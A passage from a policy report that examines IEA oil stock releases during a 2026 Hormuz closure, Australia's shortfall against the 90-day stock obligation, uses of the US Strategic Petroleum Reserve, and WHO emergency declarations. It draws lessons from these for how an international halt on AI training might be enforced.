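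A firmer schedule followed on 13 November. Members had released 349 million barrels and planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, including about 37 million from the US reserve and 33 million from Europe, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026). That would bring the total to about 420 million barrels, which is 20 million more than the headline figure announced in March, but slightly less than the sum of that month's country list if the 420 million includes Canada's extra production. The release was still under way at the start of December.

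### What the releases did to prices

Oil prices respond to news, so an announcement can move them well before any oil arrives. Traders who learn that 60 million barrels are coming next month will sell today. The price should then move again on delivery only if the amount or timing differs from what they expected.

Economists can estimate the first effect with an event study, which compares prices just before and after an announcement. The method is unreliable if other important news breaks on the same day or if traders have already guessed the decision.

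Both problems affect the evidence from 1991. US crude fell from $32 a barrel to just over $21 on 17 January, the day members put their plan into effect. No emergency oil had yet reached a refinery, so the extra oil itself cannot explain the fall. The air war against Iraq had begun hours earlier and was going well, and Saudi Arabia's oilfields were intact. That news probably affected the price more than the release, which traders had known about for days.

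The 2011 release is a better test because it surprised the market. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, fell by about 6% on 23 June, to around $107. The announcement's effect was short-lived, and within about two weeks Brent was above its earlier level, although most of the oil had not yet been delivered. It is harder to tell whether the price would have risen further without the release, because supply and demand were also changing during those weeks.

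The first announcement in 2022 did not visibly calm the market. Brent rose by about 7% on 1 March, the day of the decision, and was near $128 a week later. Fear of losing Russian oil outweighed the announced 60 million barrels, and some traders may have taken the small release as a sign that governments had little else to offer. Brent fell by about 5% on 31 March, when the United States announced a much larger release of its own, but barely moved the next day, when the IEA's members agreed to their second action. By early June it was above $120 again.

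People who credit the releases with lowering prices usually rely on models, because daily prices cannot show what would have happened otherwise. In July 2022 the US Treasury estimated that the American and allied releases had together lowered US petrol prices by between 17 and 42 cents a gallon. The basic calculation behind such estimates is:

fall in price (%) ≈ extra supply (%) ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

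An elasticity is the percentage by which demand or supply changes when the price changes by 1%, here taken as a positive number. The 2026 release added 1.6 million barrels a day, roughly 1.5% of the 102 million or so that the world consumed. If the elasticities of demand and supply add up to 0.1, the release kept the price about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. If they add up to 0.3, the price was only about 5% lower. These elasticities are illustrative, but they show how competent analysts can disagree by a factor of three about the effect of the same release. The effect would also be smaller if buyers stored some of the oil, or if companies held smaller stocks because they expected governments to step in.

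Oil prices in 2026 offer little evidence that the release calmed the market. In March, the headline of IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* included the words "Markets Not Convinced". North Sea crude peaked at $136 a barrel in early October, nearly double its pre-war price, after members had delivered more than three-quarters of the pledged oil. By mid-November it had fallen to about $93, according to The Tribune's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026* (2026).

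The recovery of oil production explains that fall better than the emergency stocks do. World output rose by 3 million barrels a day in September and by another 2.3 million in October, and each increase was larger than the average flow from the emergency release. On 13 November Brent lost its earlier gains after the IEA published its monthly report. The report contained both the new release schedule and a forecast that supply would exceed demand, as Arab News' *IEA* (2026) described, so an event study could not separate their effects on the price.

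The case for the release is that the shortage might otherwise have been much worse. The IEA called it a "significant and welcome buffer", and by the end of September the global oil stocks it tracks were 509 million barrels below their pre-war level. If that count includes government reserves, emergency oil could account for up to three-fifths of the fall. Without it, companies would have had to draw much more from their own stocks, or prices would have had to rise until people used less oil. The release probably lowered prices while the oil was flowing, but the size of the effect is not established, and it was too small to prevent a record rise in diesel prices.

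### When the loss is larger than the flow from reserves

Headline totals are a poor guide to whether a reserve can cover a supply shortfall, because a reserve has a maximum drawdown rate. Pumps, pipelines, docks and the time needed to sell the oil limit how much can leave storage in a day.

President Macron of France compared the 400 million barrels to 20 days of exports through Hormuz, but no one could have delivered the oil that quickly. Business Day noted that even 100 million barrels in a month would amount to about 3.3 million a day, compared with a disruption of around 20 million. Members averaged 1.6 million barrels a day, or 8% of the strait's normal flow.

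When the loss is this large, a reserve can reduce the shortage and give other producers and shippers time to adjust, but other supply or lower demand has to make up most of the difference. In the second quarter of 2026, world oil demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, according to IEA figures in The Tribune. High prices and a weaker economy cut consumption by about three times as much as the emergency release added to supply.

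The type of oil also matters, because crude from the US reserve could not directly replace diesel from a closed or damaged refinery. The IEA estimated that disruptions in the Middle East and Russia had removed about 1.3 million barrels a day of diesel and similar fuel from the export market in September. The 20 million barrels promised on 15 October would cover that loss for about 15 days. Members had more than 200 million barrels of diesel in public stocks, but using them quickly would have left Europe with little protection in the winter.

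### Unanimous pledges and uneven delivery

Spain's government authorised the phased release of up to 11.5 million barrels, all from industry stocks, on 17 March, within a week of the IEA's decision. The first phase put 3.75 million barrels on the market, and the government waited seven months before announcing a second of 4.4 million, according to Infobae's *España liberará otros 4,4 millones de barriles de las reservas estratégicas* (2026). It kept the remaining 3 million or so under review. Infobae described the IEA's March agreement as covering 90 days, which would have required members to release about 4.4 million barrels a day in total.

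In 2022, Spain had released the full amount the IEA listed for it, about 6 million barrels, according to Al-Anba's *إسبانيا لا تعتزم إعادة تكوين مخزون الوقود قبل نهاية العام*. Its delay in 2026 was therefore a choice about when to use the oil. Other members also released part of their pledge and waited to see how the market developed.

Belgium pledged only 0.3 million barrels, but its government did not agree to release the oil until 3 November, nearly eight months after the vote. Its energy minister, Mathieu Bihet, had argued that reserves exist to guarantee supply, not to control prices, according to OilReview's *Бельгія вирішила вивільнити 35 тис. тонн дизельного пального зі стратегічних резервів* (2026). Belgian law also requires the government to sell the diesel at the market price. France, which had voted for the same action with a different purpose, sold its diesel to distributors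 at a discount, and one supermarket chain cut its pump price by 21 cents a litre.

The United States, which pressed hardest for faster releases, also missed its own timetable by months. In March its energy department expected to deliver 172 million barrels in about 120 days, finishing in the summer. By 27 November the reserve had fallen from about 415 million barrels to 270.5 million, its lowest level since 1982, and deliveries under the pledge were continuing, as UA.News' *US oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1982* reported. Total deliveries could be higher than that fall of about 145 million barrels if companies returned borrowed oil in the meantime.

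The IEA could do little about any of this. Before the October meeting Birol wrote to ask governments that had not met their commitments to hurry, but the agreement contained no penalty for being late. Deliveries had slowed by the autumn. The schedule announced in November was about 0.6 million barrels a day, roughly twice the pace of September and October. Governments probably changed their behaviour because of the American threat to cut off diesel, which came from outside the IEA's rules.

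Political pressure may also fade before all the promised oil is delivered. Eleven European countries promised 20.5 million barrels of diesel by the end of January. Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026) reports that Kpler, a company that tracks oil cargoes, had expected interest in the releases to fade after the US elections on 3 November and doubted that all the promised oil would arrive. The November schedule, which was still only a plan, suggested otherwise.

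Voluntary coordination worked well for the vote in March, but less well for what governments had to do afterwards. Oil released late is still useful in a crisis that lasts for months. An AI halt leaves less room for delay, because a government that voted for it but acted eight months later, as Belgium did with its diesel, could give a developer time to finish a training run.

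## Members that fall short of the 90-day stock obligation

Members can release only oil they already hold, and the 90-day obligation is meant to ensure they hold enough. *Australia's liquid fuel security* (Smith, 2026) records that Australia has held less than the required amount since February 2012. The treaty's one built-in penalty for falling short has never applied.

### How the IEA counts the days

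The calculation compares the oil a country has now with what it imported last year:

days of cover = emergency reserves ÷ average daily net imports in the previous calendar year

Net imports are imports minus exports, so a country that exports more than it imports has no obligation. In 2026 this exempted the United States, Canada, Norway and Mexico, according to IntelliNews' *How long would countries' oil stocks last?*, although the United States had the largest emergency reserve of any member.

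An annex to the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* counts oil in refinery tanks, bulk terminals, barges and tankers in port toward the 90-day obligation, but excludes oil in pipelines, service stations, military stores and tankers at sea. The IEA converts refined products to their crude oil equivalent, multiplying by 1.065 if it counts nearly all products or by 1.25 if it counts only the main fuels. It then subtracts 10% for oil that nobody could use, such as the sludge at the bottom of a tank. The founders meant the 10% as a stopgap until members agreed on a better measure, but the IEA still uses it.

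A member can count oil stored in another country toward the obligation if that country's government has agreed not to block its transfer in an emergency. A member can also buy a "ticket", a contractual right to purchase a set amount of someone else's oil during a fixed period. The oil stays in the seller's tank unless the buyer uses the right.

In December 2014 Australia held stocks equivalent to 4,275 kilotonnes of crude oil, or 52 days of net imports, according to the Parliament of Australia. If that total already excluded the 10% deduction, net imports averaged about 82 kilotonnes a day. Ninety days at that rate is about 7,400 kilotonnes, so Australia was short by about 3,100 kilotonnes, or 23 million barrels. The same stocks would have met the obligation if net imports had been 47 kilotonnes a day. A country with declining oilfields can therefore fall below 90 days without drawing down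 its stocks, because its net imports rise.

The obligation started at 60 days. The Governing Board raised it to 70 days from mid-1976 and then suggested adding six days a year to reach 90 on 1 January 1980, according to the IEA's history. Under the treaty, the oil-sharing formula would treat every member as having a 90-day commitment from the date the Board chose, but members only had to "endeavour" to hold 90 days of stocks by then.

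Because the obligation is based on the previous year's imports, it shrinks after a crisis or recession in which a country imported less. In 1982 the Board responded to falling imports by asking members to try to hold 90 days of their three-year average imports if that was higher. The Hormuz closure could similarly reduce obligations in 2027.

### How Australia fell below 90 days

Australia joined the IEA in 1979 as a net exporter, so it had no stockholding obligation at first. *Liquid fuel security* (Laidlaw 2020) recounts that in the same year an official advisory committee recommended that the government consider strategic stockpiles "as a matter of high priority". A 1986 policy review predicted growing dependence on imports but found it extremely difficult to decide how much to spend on insurance against supply disruptions.

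Australia's oil production peaked in 2000 at about 800,000 barrels a day and fell to 220,000 by 2025, according to SBS's *The 90-day question looming over Australia's fuel price pain*. Six of the country's eight refineries closed over about 20 years because newer Asian plants could supply fuel more cheaply. The closures probably reduced the stocks Australia can count toward the 90 days, since crude in a refinery's tanks qualifies but fuel on a ship from Singapore does not.

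The Australian Institute of Petroleum, an oil industry body, argued in *Liquid Fuels Stockholdings in Australia and the IEA Obligation* that falling further below 90 days created "no heightened supply risk", partly because companies could divert ships between Australian ports. Energy minister Angus Taylor made a similar case by adding oil at sea and abroad to the IEA's count, which gave an average of 86.6 days for 2019, according to AAP's *Does Australia have close to 90 days of oil reserves?*. Ships at sea make a country safer in normal times, but they are a poor substitute for a reserve if deliveries by sea might stop.

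In 2016 Australia presented the IEA with a plan to comply by 2026. It would first buy tickets and require companies to report their stocks, then build up the rest of the required oil from 2020. The IEA commended the plan in 2018. Energy News Bulletin reported that Australia's stocks fell below 50 days for the first time that year. The lowest level since then has not been established. By January 2020 Australia had 55 days of cover, only three of them from tickets.

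That April, with the pandemic depressing oil prices, the government said it would spend A$94 million on crude to store in the US reserve for an initial ten years. Outside estimates put the purchase at 2.7 million to more than 5 million barrels, roughly four to eight days of cover at the 2014 rate of imports. Laidlaw noted that oil stored in the US helps Australia comply with the treaty, but that its value as a national reserve is less clear because it would have to be shipped across the Pacific and be suitable for an Australian refinery.

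The government then required importers and refiners to hold minimum stocks of petrol, diesel and jet fuel in Australia, under the Fuel Security Act 2021. It measures these stocks in days of consumption rather than days of net imports, and it raised the minimum for diesel from 20 to 32 days in 2024. By the IEA's measure, Australia still had only 50 days of stocks at the end of 2025. On 3 March 2026, three days after the war with Iran began, energy minister Chris Bowen said Australia did not plan to reach 90 days, according to Argus Media's *Australia's oil refineries supplied until May* (2026). He considered the domestic minimum sufficient.

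Bowen estimated that compliance would cost A$20 billion over four years, mostly for storage. That is the cost of keeping the oil in Australia. In 2019 the government set aside A$10 million for tickets covering up to 280 kilotonnes, or about A$5 a barrel. The gap at the end of 2025 was 40 days, or about 34 million barrels at that year's rate of petrol, diesel and jet fuel imports. Tickets at the 2019 price would have covered it for about A$170 million a year. Such a large purchase would have raised the price, and enough tickets might not have been available, but cost alone does not explain the shortfall. Australian governments evidently cared more about having fuel that Australians could use than about satisfying the IEA.

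### Australia in the Hormuz crisis

When the IEA asked members to release stocks in March, Australia's energy minister, Chris Bowen, described the request as "a voluntary call", according to Energy News Bulletin. He then let companies release up to 20% of the petrol and diesel they are required to hold, or up to 762 million litres, to relieve shortages in regional Australia. In *More fuel for regional Australians*, he blamed the shortages on a spike in demand, since the expected ships were still arriving. At the peak of the shortages, more than 500 service stations had run out of at least one fuel.

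A full 90-day reserve might not have prevented this. The immediate problem was moving fuel inland faster than panicking drivers could buy it, and crude stored in the United States would not have helped. Australia would have needed a larger reserve if Asian refineries had stopped exporting. South Korea and Singapore, Australia's two largest suppliers, get about 70% of their crude from the Middle East.

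Australia's contribution to the rest of the IEA was small. The 762 million litres are about 4.8 million barrels, or 1.2% of the 400 million that members announced, although Australia uses about 2.4% of members' oil. Using stored fuel at home can still help other countries if it reduces imports. Australia's petrol stocks rose from 36 days' worth in March to 41 in early October, with the later figure taken from International Business Times' *Australia Fuel Crisis Update*, but it did draw on its diesel for a time. Diesel stocks fell from 34 days' worth on 3 March to 30 later that month and stood at 32 in early October, but they were back at 34 on 31 October, according to Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026). Any relief for other buyers was temporary, because Australia later had to compete for scarce diesel to rebuild its stocks.

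The crisis changed policy after years of IEA reviews had not. Smith records that in May the government announced a state-owned reserve of about a billion litres of diesel and jet fuel, and set aside A$3.2 billion for it in the 2026–27 budget. It also promised to raise the industry minimum by ten days by 2030, according to the Australian Government's *Building Australia's fuel security with strategic fuel reserves*. Together, the two steps would add at most about 20 days by the IEA's measure, leaving Australia near 70 days.

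### Reviews without penalties

Members report their stocks to the IEA, and the Standing Group on Emergency Questions, a committee of member governments, reviews them. If a country is short, the Governing Board may adopt recommendations by majority vote. In 1993 it urged several members to comply "at the earliest possible date" and to provide definite timetables. Australia's 2016 plan was such a timetable, but its government abandoned the goal in the year it was due.

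Shortfalls used to be more common. In October 1984, six of the 18 members with an obligation were below 90 days, four of them by ten days or more, according to GAO's *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985). Those four had generally been short since early 1983 or before. GAO did not name them, but it described Türkiye as having no compulsory industry stocks, no stockholding association and no government reserve for IEA purposes. Canada and Norway had none of these either, but as net exporters they didn't need them. The IEA had given Türkiye, Austria and France extra time to comply when they joined.

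By March 2026 Australia was the only member in breach, according to SBS. The IEA's reviews probably don't explain all of that improvement. Members of the European Community also had stock obligations under Community law, so some governments would have had to store oil anyway.

The built-in penalty works through the sharing formula, which is calculated as if every member held its required reserves. In the earlier three-country example, B received a supply right of 4.41 units and was expected to draw another 0.24 from its reserves. If B had no reserves, it would have to cut its consumption by about 12% instead of 7%. The penalty would apply only if members activated the system for a group-wide loss.

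If a single member lost its oil, the incentive would instead be to hold smaller reserves. Full reserves can keep a country from qualifying for help under Article 17, as they might have done to Japan in 2026. A country with empty reserves would qualify sooner, and the other members would have to supply it.

### When the group's surplus is a good excuse

According to the IEA's history, a few countries fell short, but the group's performance was "more than satisfactory" because total stocks exceeded the total commitment. In its figures for 1975 to 1994, the group's stocks never fall below 109 days. In March 2026 members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in public reserves and roughly 600 million in compulsory industry stocks. Australia's shortfall of 34 million barrels was about 2% of the combined total.

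This defence is reasonable up to a point. Oil trades on a world market, so a barrel that Japan releases also lowers the price in Australia, and other members can easily make up for a small gap. But their surplus has to be usable. GAO found that by the IEA's count the United States had about 300 days of emergency stocks in March 1983, although its strategic reserve covered only 73. Most of the rest was oil that companies needed for normal operations. They held 747 million barrels of crude and the main fuels, and needed at least 630 million of those to keep the supply system running smoothly. The surplus must also be the right kind of oil, as the diesel shortage of autumn 2026 showed, and its owners must be willing to release it.

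A surplus can excuse a small shortfall that a government is working to correct. It is a weaker excuse for a rich country that has been short for 14 years and has stopped trying to comply, because other members could make the same argument until the surplus was gone. Tony Wood of the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, told SBS that "it seems silly" to belong to an agreement and not comply with it, and suggested renegotiating the terms. That would at least bring the obligation into line with what members actually do, although amending the treaty requires unanimity.

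In an AI halt, the other governments could not make up for one that refused to comply. If 31 countries stopped training and one with enough chips continued, its developers might still produce the model the halt was meant to prevent. A country with a few dozen chips would matter much less, so the share of governments complying would be a poor measure of whether a halt was working. Inspectors would have to check each country with enough chips, and other governments would need a penalty they could impose before a training run finished.

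## Use of the US oil reserve for prices and budgets

The United States built the world's largest emergency stockpile of crude oil, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, and then sold much of it, partly to lower prices and partly to pay for unrelated federal spending. When the Hormuz crisis began, the reserve held about 415 million barrels, nearly 300 million fewer than before 2017.

Congress authorised the reserve in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 to soften severe supply disruptions and meet US obligations under the IEA's treaty. The act allowed for up to 1 billion barrels, but the four sites in Texas and Louisiana can hold only 714 million. The oil is stored in 60 caverns that engineers dissolved out of underground salt. Operators pump water into the bottom of a cavern to push the oil out through a well. According to GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), the reserve must be able to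 release 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days and start within 13 days of an order. Filling the reserve is about six times slower than releasing oil from it.

### Four ways to take oil out

The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office, distinguishes four kinds of release:

- An emergency drawdown is a sale that follows a presidential finding that a severe supply interruption, or the country's duties to the IEA, require it.
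- An exchange is a loan. Companies take oil now and return it later with extra barrels as payment.
- A test sale checks that the pumps and the paperwork work. It cannot exceed 5 million barrels.
- A non-emergency sale happens because Congress has passed a law ordering one, usually to raise money.

Under the U.S. Code's *Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* (2023), a severe price rise justifies an emergency drawdown only if it results from an emergency that has significantly reduced supply and is likely to do major harm to the economy. Congress added this wording in 1992. For lesser shortages, the law allows a drawdown of up to 30 million barrels over 60 days, provided the reserve stays above a minimum level. The U.S. Code's section on exchanges sets no maximum volume and requires no presidential finding.

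### Releases since 1985

The volumes below come mainly from the Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases* and from GAO.

| Purpose | Date | Event | Legal form | Million barrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 1991 | Gulf War | Emergency drawdown | 17.3 |
| Emergency | 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | Emergency drawdown | 11.0 |
| Emergency | 2011 | Civil war in Libya | Emergency drawdown | 30.6 |
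| Emergency and prices | 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Emergency drawdown | 180.0 |
| Emergency and prices | 2026 | Closure of Hormuz | Exchange | 172 pledged |
| Local emergencies | 1996–2022 | Twelve sets of loans after storms, blocked channels and pipeline faults | Exchange | About 35 |
| Prices | November 2021 | High fuel prices after the pandemic | Exchange | 32.0 |
| Heating oil | September–October 2000 | Low stocks, shortly before a presidential election | Exchange | 30.0 |
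| Heating oil | 2000 | Paying for a separate heating oil reserve | Exchange | 2.8 |
| Budget | 1996–97 | Reducing the federal deficit | Ordered by Congress | 23.0 |
| Budget | Fiscal years 2017–23 | Paying for other federal spending | Ordered by Congress | 119.1 |
| Upkeep | 1996 | Closing an unsafe storage site | Ordered by Congress | 5.1 |
| Upkeep | Fiscal years 2017–21 | Repairing the reserve | Ordered by Congress | 21.8 |
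| Upkeep | 1998–99 | Swapping heavy Mexican crude for better oil | Exchange | 11.0 |
| Testing | 1985, 1990, 2014 | Three trials of the system | Test sale | 9.9 |

The size of the 2021 release is uncertain. The Department of Energy lists a loan of 32 million barrels that November, but GAO says that companies stored 32 million barrels in the reserve starting in 2020 and got 29.5 million back in 2021.

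Emergency releases are also hard to distinguish from releases meant to lower prices. President Biden called the 2021 release a "major effort to moderate the price of oil", according to Fox Business' *US emergency oil stockpiles drop to lowest level since 1983*. His 2022 release had the same aim, but it also responded to a war and was part of two IEA collective actions. In 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that IEA members had agreed to President Trump's "request to lower energy prices", according to Rigzone's *DOE Continues 'Swift Execution' of 172MM Barrel SPR Exchange*.

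Politicians' views of such releases tend to depend on who is president. In 2022 Trump attacked Biden for draining the reserve before the midterm elections, but by June 2026 his own administration was draining it faster ahead of another midterm (Egan 2026, *US emergency oil stockpile tumbles to lowest since the Reagan administration*). Congressional Republicans had proposed limits on releases under Biden, but supported Trump's. "It's like the rainy day fund. It's raining," Senator James Lankford said (Portuondo, Davidson and Acharya 2026, *‘Fine’: GOP shrugs at Trump oil release after past concerns*). He had a point, since the closure of Hormuz cut supply much more than the 2022 disruption did.

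### Selling oil to pay for other laws

When members of Congress write a law that spends money, they often look for income to offset the cost. Receipts from oil sales count as such income, so a law can order reserve oil to be sold several years later and appear not to increase the deficit. Laws on transport and medical research have both raised money this way. The National Taxpayers Union's *A Legislative ATM* criticises the practice.

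The 1996 sales show how badly timed such sales can be. Congress ordered the department to raise $227 million that fiscal year, so a lower oil price meant selling more barrels. The department sold 12.8 million barrels at an average of $17.81 a barrel, while buyers in the 1985 test sale had paid at least $27.69.

These sales became annual in 2017. The National Taxpayers Union says budget measures have taken 280 million barrels from the reserve since 2015, but GAO's figures for fiscal years 2017 to 2023 add up to 141 million, including oil sold to pay for repairs. The higher figure may include 140 million barrels of planned sales that Congress cancelled after the 2022 release.

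Congress offset the cost of that cancellation by taking back $10.4 billion of the revenue from the 2022 sales, which the department could otherwise have spent on refilling the reserve. The cancellation therefore kept oil in the caverns for about $74 a barrel, a reasonable price. As of May 2026, existing laws still required the department to sell another 92.6 million barrels by 2031.

### How much the 2022 release lowered petrol prices

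*The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release*, a Treasury analysis by two officials, Harris and Wolfram (2022), estimated that the combined releases lowered gasoline prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. The estimate for the American oil alone was 13 to 31 cents.

They treated the releases as an extra 1.33 million barrels of supply a day and assumed that other supply did not respond to the price. They then used demand elasticities of 0.20 and 0.08. Taking world consumption as 100 million barrels a day and crude at $105 a barrel, round figures that reproduce their range, the calculation is:

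1.33% ÷ 0.20 ≈ 6.7% ≈ $7 a barrel ≈ 17 cents a gallon

1.33% ÷ 0.08 ≈ 16.6% ≈ $17.50 a barrel ≈ 42 cents a gallon

The last step divides by the 42 gallons in a barrel and assumes that petrol stations passed on the whole saving. Harris and Wolfram warned that this might not have happened, because refineries were short of capacity.

Their second method used the total volume released instead of the daily flow. It relied on a 2017 model by economists Richard Newell and Brian Prest, and gave an estimate of 38 cents. Newell and Prest had studied much smaller changes in stocks over shorter periods, so applying their model to 240 million barrels is a large extrapolation.

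The first method's result depends heavily on the assumed elasticity of supply. An elasticity of 0.1 gives only 11 to 18 cents. Companies may also have stored some of the extra oil, since private US crude stocks rose by 17 million barrels between late March and mid-July. Harris and Wolfram judged this effect minor and left it out.

Other estimates are lower. When Biden announced the release, Patrick De Haan of the price-tracking company GasBuddy predicted that petrol prices would fall by 10 to 20 cents, according to The Hill's *Will Biden's SPR release lower gas prices?*. Economist Lutz Kilian told Mahoning Matters that the reserve's effect on petrol prices "tends to be modest". Visualizing Energy's *Can releases from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve lower energy prices?* reports that research has found effects of a few cents, because releases are tiny compared with world production and stocks.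 That research covers earlier, smaller releases, so it probably understates the effect in 2022.

An effect of 10 to 20 cents is easier to defend than one of 40 cents, and is about 2% to 4% of the average price that spring. The White House's *Department of Energy Releases New Notice of Sale* (2022) gave only the top of the Treasury's range for the price reduction, "up to about 40 cents".

### Spending the oil early or keeping it

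An oil reserve may do little good if governments refuse to use it when prices are high. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) argued this while the IEA was holding off on releasing oil after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The editorial said traders needed evidence that governments would release their stocks, and that even a small sale could provide it. It also objected to waiting for a physical shortage, because high prices slow the economy and so reduce oil use. The shortage may then never appear in the figures, and governments will seem to have been right to wait.

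Changes in the oil market have strengthened this argument. The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020 and is now less likely to run short, but its consumers still pay prices that depend on the world market. GAO accepts that reducing price shocks is part of the reserve's modern purpose.

The case against the 2022 release is that it was too large for the loss of supply. The IEA had feared that Russia's production would fall by 3 million barrels a day, but by August its exports were down by only 400,000 to 450,000, according to Mint's *America has lost its oil buffer*. The United States was then releasing almost 900,000 barrels a day, about twice the fall in Russian exports. Biden could not have known this in March, but the figures were available while the release continued that autumn.

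The United States was still able to respond in 2026 with a smaller reserve. It pledged nearly as much oil as it had released in 2022, although this was now 41% of its stock. *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1982* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported withdrawals of 39.4 million barrels in May, or about 1.3 million a day, which is less than a third of the design rate.

The effect on the next emergency is much more serious. Analysts expected the reserve to fall from 270.5 million barrels in early December to about 240 million once deliveries finished, according to Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*. That would be the lowest level since weekly records began in August 1982. Mike Sommers, head of the industry lobby the American Petroleum Institute, has said that the reserve must be at least 20% full to operate. On that basis, only about 97 million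 barrels would be usable. Some analysts think the reserve is already close to its minimum, and oil flows more slowly as the caverns empty.

Oil saved in 2022 would have been valuable in 2026, but perhaps not much more valuable than in 2022. Another 180 million barrels could have supplied about 1 million a day for six months. By the Treasury's method, that would have lowered crude prices by 5% to 12%, about the same as in 2022, and crude prices peaked at similar levels in both crises. The 2022 release was therefore a defensible early use of the reserve, although it left less protection against a second shock. This defence doesn't apply to the budget sales, which together with the repair sales removed 141 million barrels when there was no emergency, almost as much as the reserve lost between March and early December 2026.

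Lending the oil should eventually reverse some of the damage. Companies are due to return more than 216 million barrels for the 172 million they borrow, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). If they all do so, the reserve could recover from 240 million barrels to about 456 million. Gardner reported in *US oil loan from emergency reserve depends on stiff premiums* (2026) that the first loans fall due in stages until September 2028. The government has allowed delays before. After the 2000 exchange, it let companies postpone some deliveries from autumn 2001 to early 2004 in return for more oil.

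### Why the reserve lasted 50 years

Small, visible uses of the reserve have given refiners a reason to defend it. In June 2000 a collapsed dry dock blocked the ship channel to two large Louisiana refineries, and the department planned a loan of reserve oil in less than 30 hours. Similar loans followed many hurricanes. BIC Magazine's *DOE authorizes 4 million barrels of emergency oil for hurricane recovery* reported that in October 2026, with the Hormuz release still under way, the department authorised up to 2 million barrels each for ExxonMobil and BP after bad weather in the Gulf. Oil & Gas Journal's *Strait of Hormuz closure highlights US, global energy security vulnerabilities* reported that the American Petroleum Institute has called for a modernised reserve with more storage sites.

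This cannot explain the early years, because the only oil to leave the reserve before 1990 was a test sale of 1 million barrels. Memories of the 1970s embargoes probably protected it then. The reserve's popularity with users has not kept it in good repair. During the 2022 release, staff had to fix leaking pipes and pumps while running the system at little more than a fifth of its design rate. A $1.4 billion repair programme has since dropped one of the four sites. Congress has set no target for how much oil the reserve should hold.

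### Keeping a halt power for emergencies

Governments would also be tempted to use a standing power to halt AI training for reasons other than an emergency. They could invoke it to delay a foreign competitor during a trade dispute, to help a domestic developer catch up, or to look decisive before an election. A questionable halt would make other governments less willing to admit inspectors and obey the next order. That damage would be much harder to measure than the drop in oil stocks after a questionable release.

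The reserve's legal limits had mixed results. The cap on test sales worked, since none of the three exceeded 5 million barrels. The minimum stock level for limited drawdowns did not protect the oil, because Congress lowered it from 500 million barrels to 252.4 million in four steps between 2016 and 2021, each time in a law that also ordered sales. The last three reductions, of 100 million, 10 million and 87.6 million barrels, equaled the amounts those laws told the department to sell. A 2015 rule barred repair sales that would interfere with limited drawdowns, but it depended on the same minimum and weakened as the minimum fell. Exchanges had no cap, and the 2026 release was an exchange.

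A limit on powers to halt AI training would be stronger in a treaty that no single government could amend than in a national law, which a legislature could change to allow an exception. The limit would also have to cover export controls, safety licences and any other power that can stop a training run, because officials could otherwise use whichever power was least restricted.

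## How the WHO declares a health emergency and what states do next

Unlike the IEA's unused oil-sharing trigger, the WHO's trigger depends on the judgement of its Director-General. Directors-General have declared nine public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) since 2009.

### From six diseases to any dangerous event

*The International Health Regulations and the U.S*, a guide from the American health policy group KFF, dates the rules to 1951, when governments adopted them as the International Sanitary Regulations. They covered cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. By 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list, so a state with an outbreak of an unknown disease had no duty to report it.

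SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002. China reported it to the WHO only in February 2003, after rumours had already reached the organisation, and the virus killed nearly 800 people in about 30 countries. The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, in force since June 2007, dropped the earlier closed list of diseases and covers any event that could spread disease across borders, including chemical and radiological events.

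The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind every WHO member that does not reject them by a deadline, so they can take effect without each parliament ratifying them. They now have 197 parties, more than the United Nations has members.

### From a local report to a declaration

Officials must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of the news reaching the national level, using a decision tool in Annex 2 of the IHR. Even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or a new type of human influenza always goes to the WHO. For other events, officials answer four questions:

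- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, through an office that the IHR call a national focal point. Oddly, a state that expects other countries to restrict travel or trade with it has an extra legal reason to report, because one of the questions is about such restrictions.

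The WHO can also use press articles, messages from doctors and other unofficial reports. It must ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply. If the government refuses an offer of help and the risk is large enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other states, so governments have less to gain from staying silent.

The Director-General then decides whether the event meets the three criteria for a PHEIC. It must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and be one that may require a coordinated international response. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although nine committee members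 opposed doing so and six were in favour.

A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The recommendations are not binding. Under Article 43, which is binding, a government may go beyond the WHO's advice only if its measures rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel and trade no more than necessary. If it turns travellers away or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours, though there is no penalty for failing to do so.

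### The 2024 amendments and the states that rejected them

After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the IHR. They adopted a much shorter set on 1 June 2024, which came into force on 19 September 2025. The best-known addition is the pandemic emergency, a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must have done, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society.

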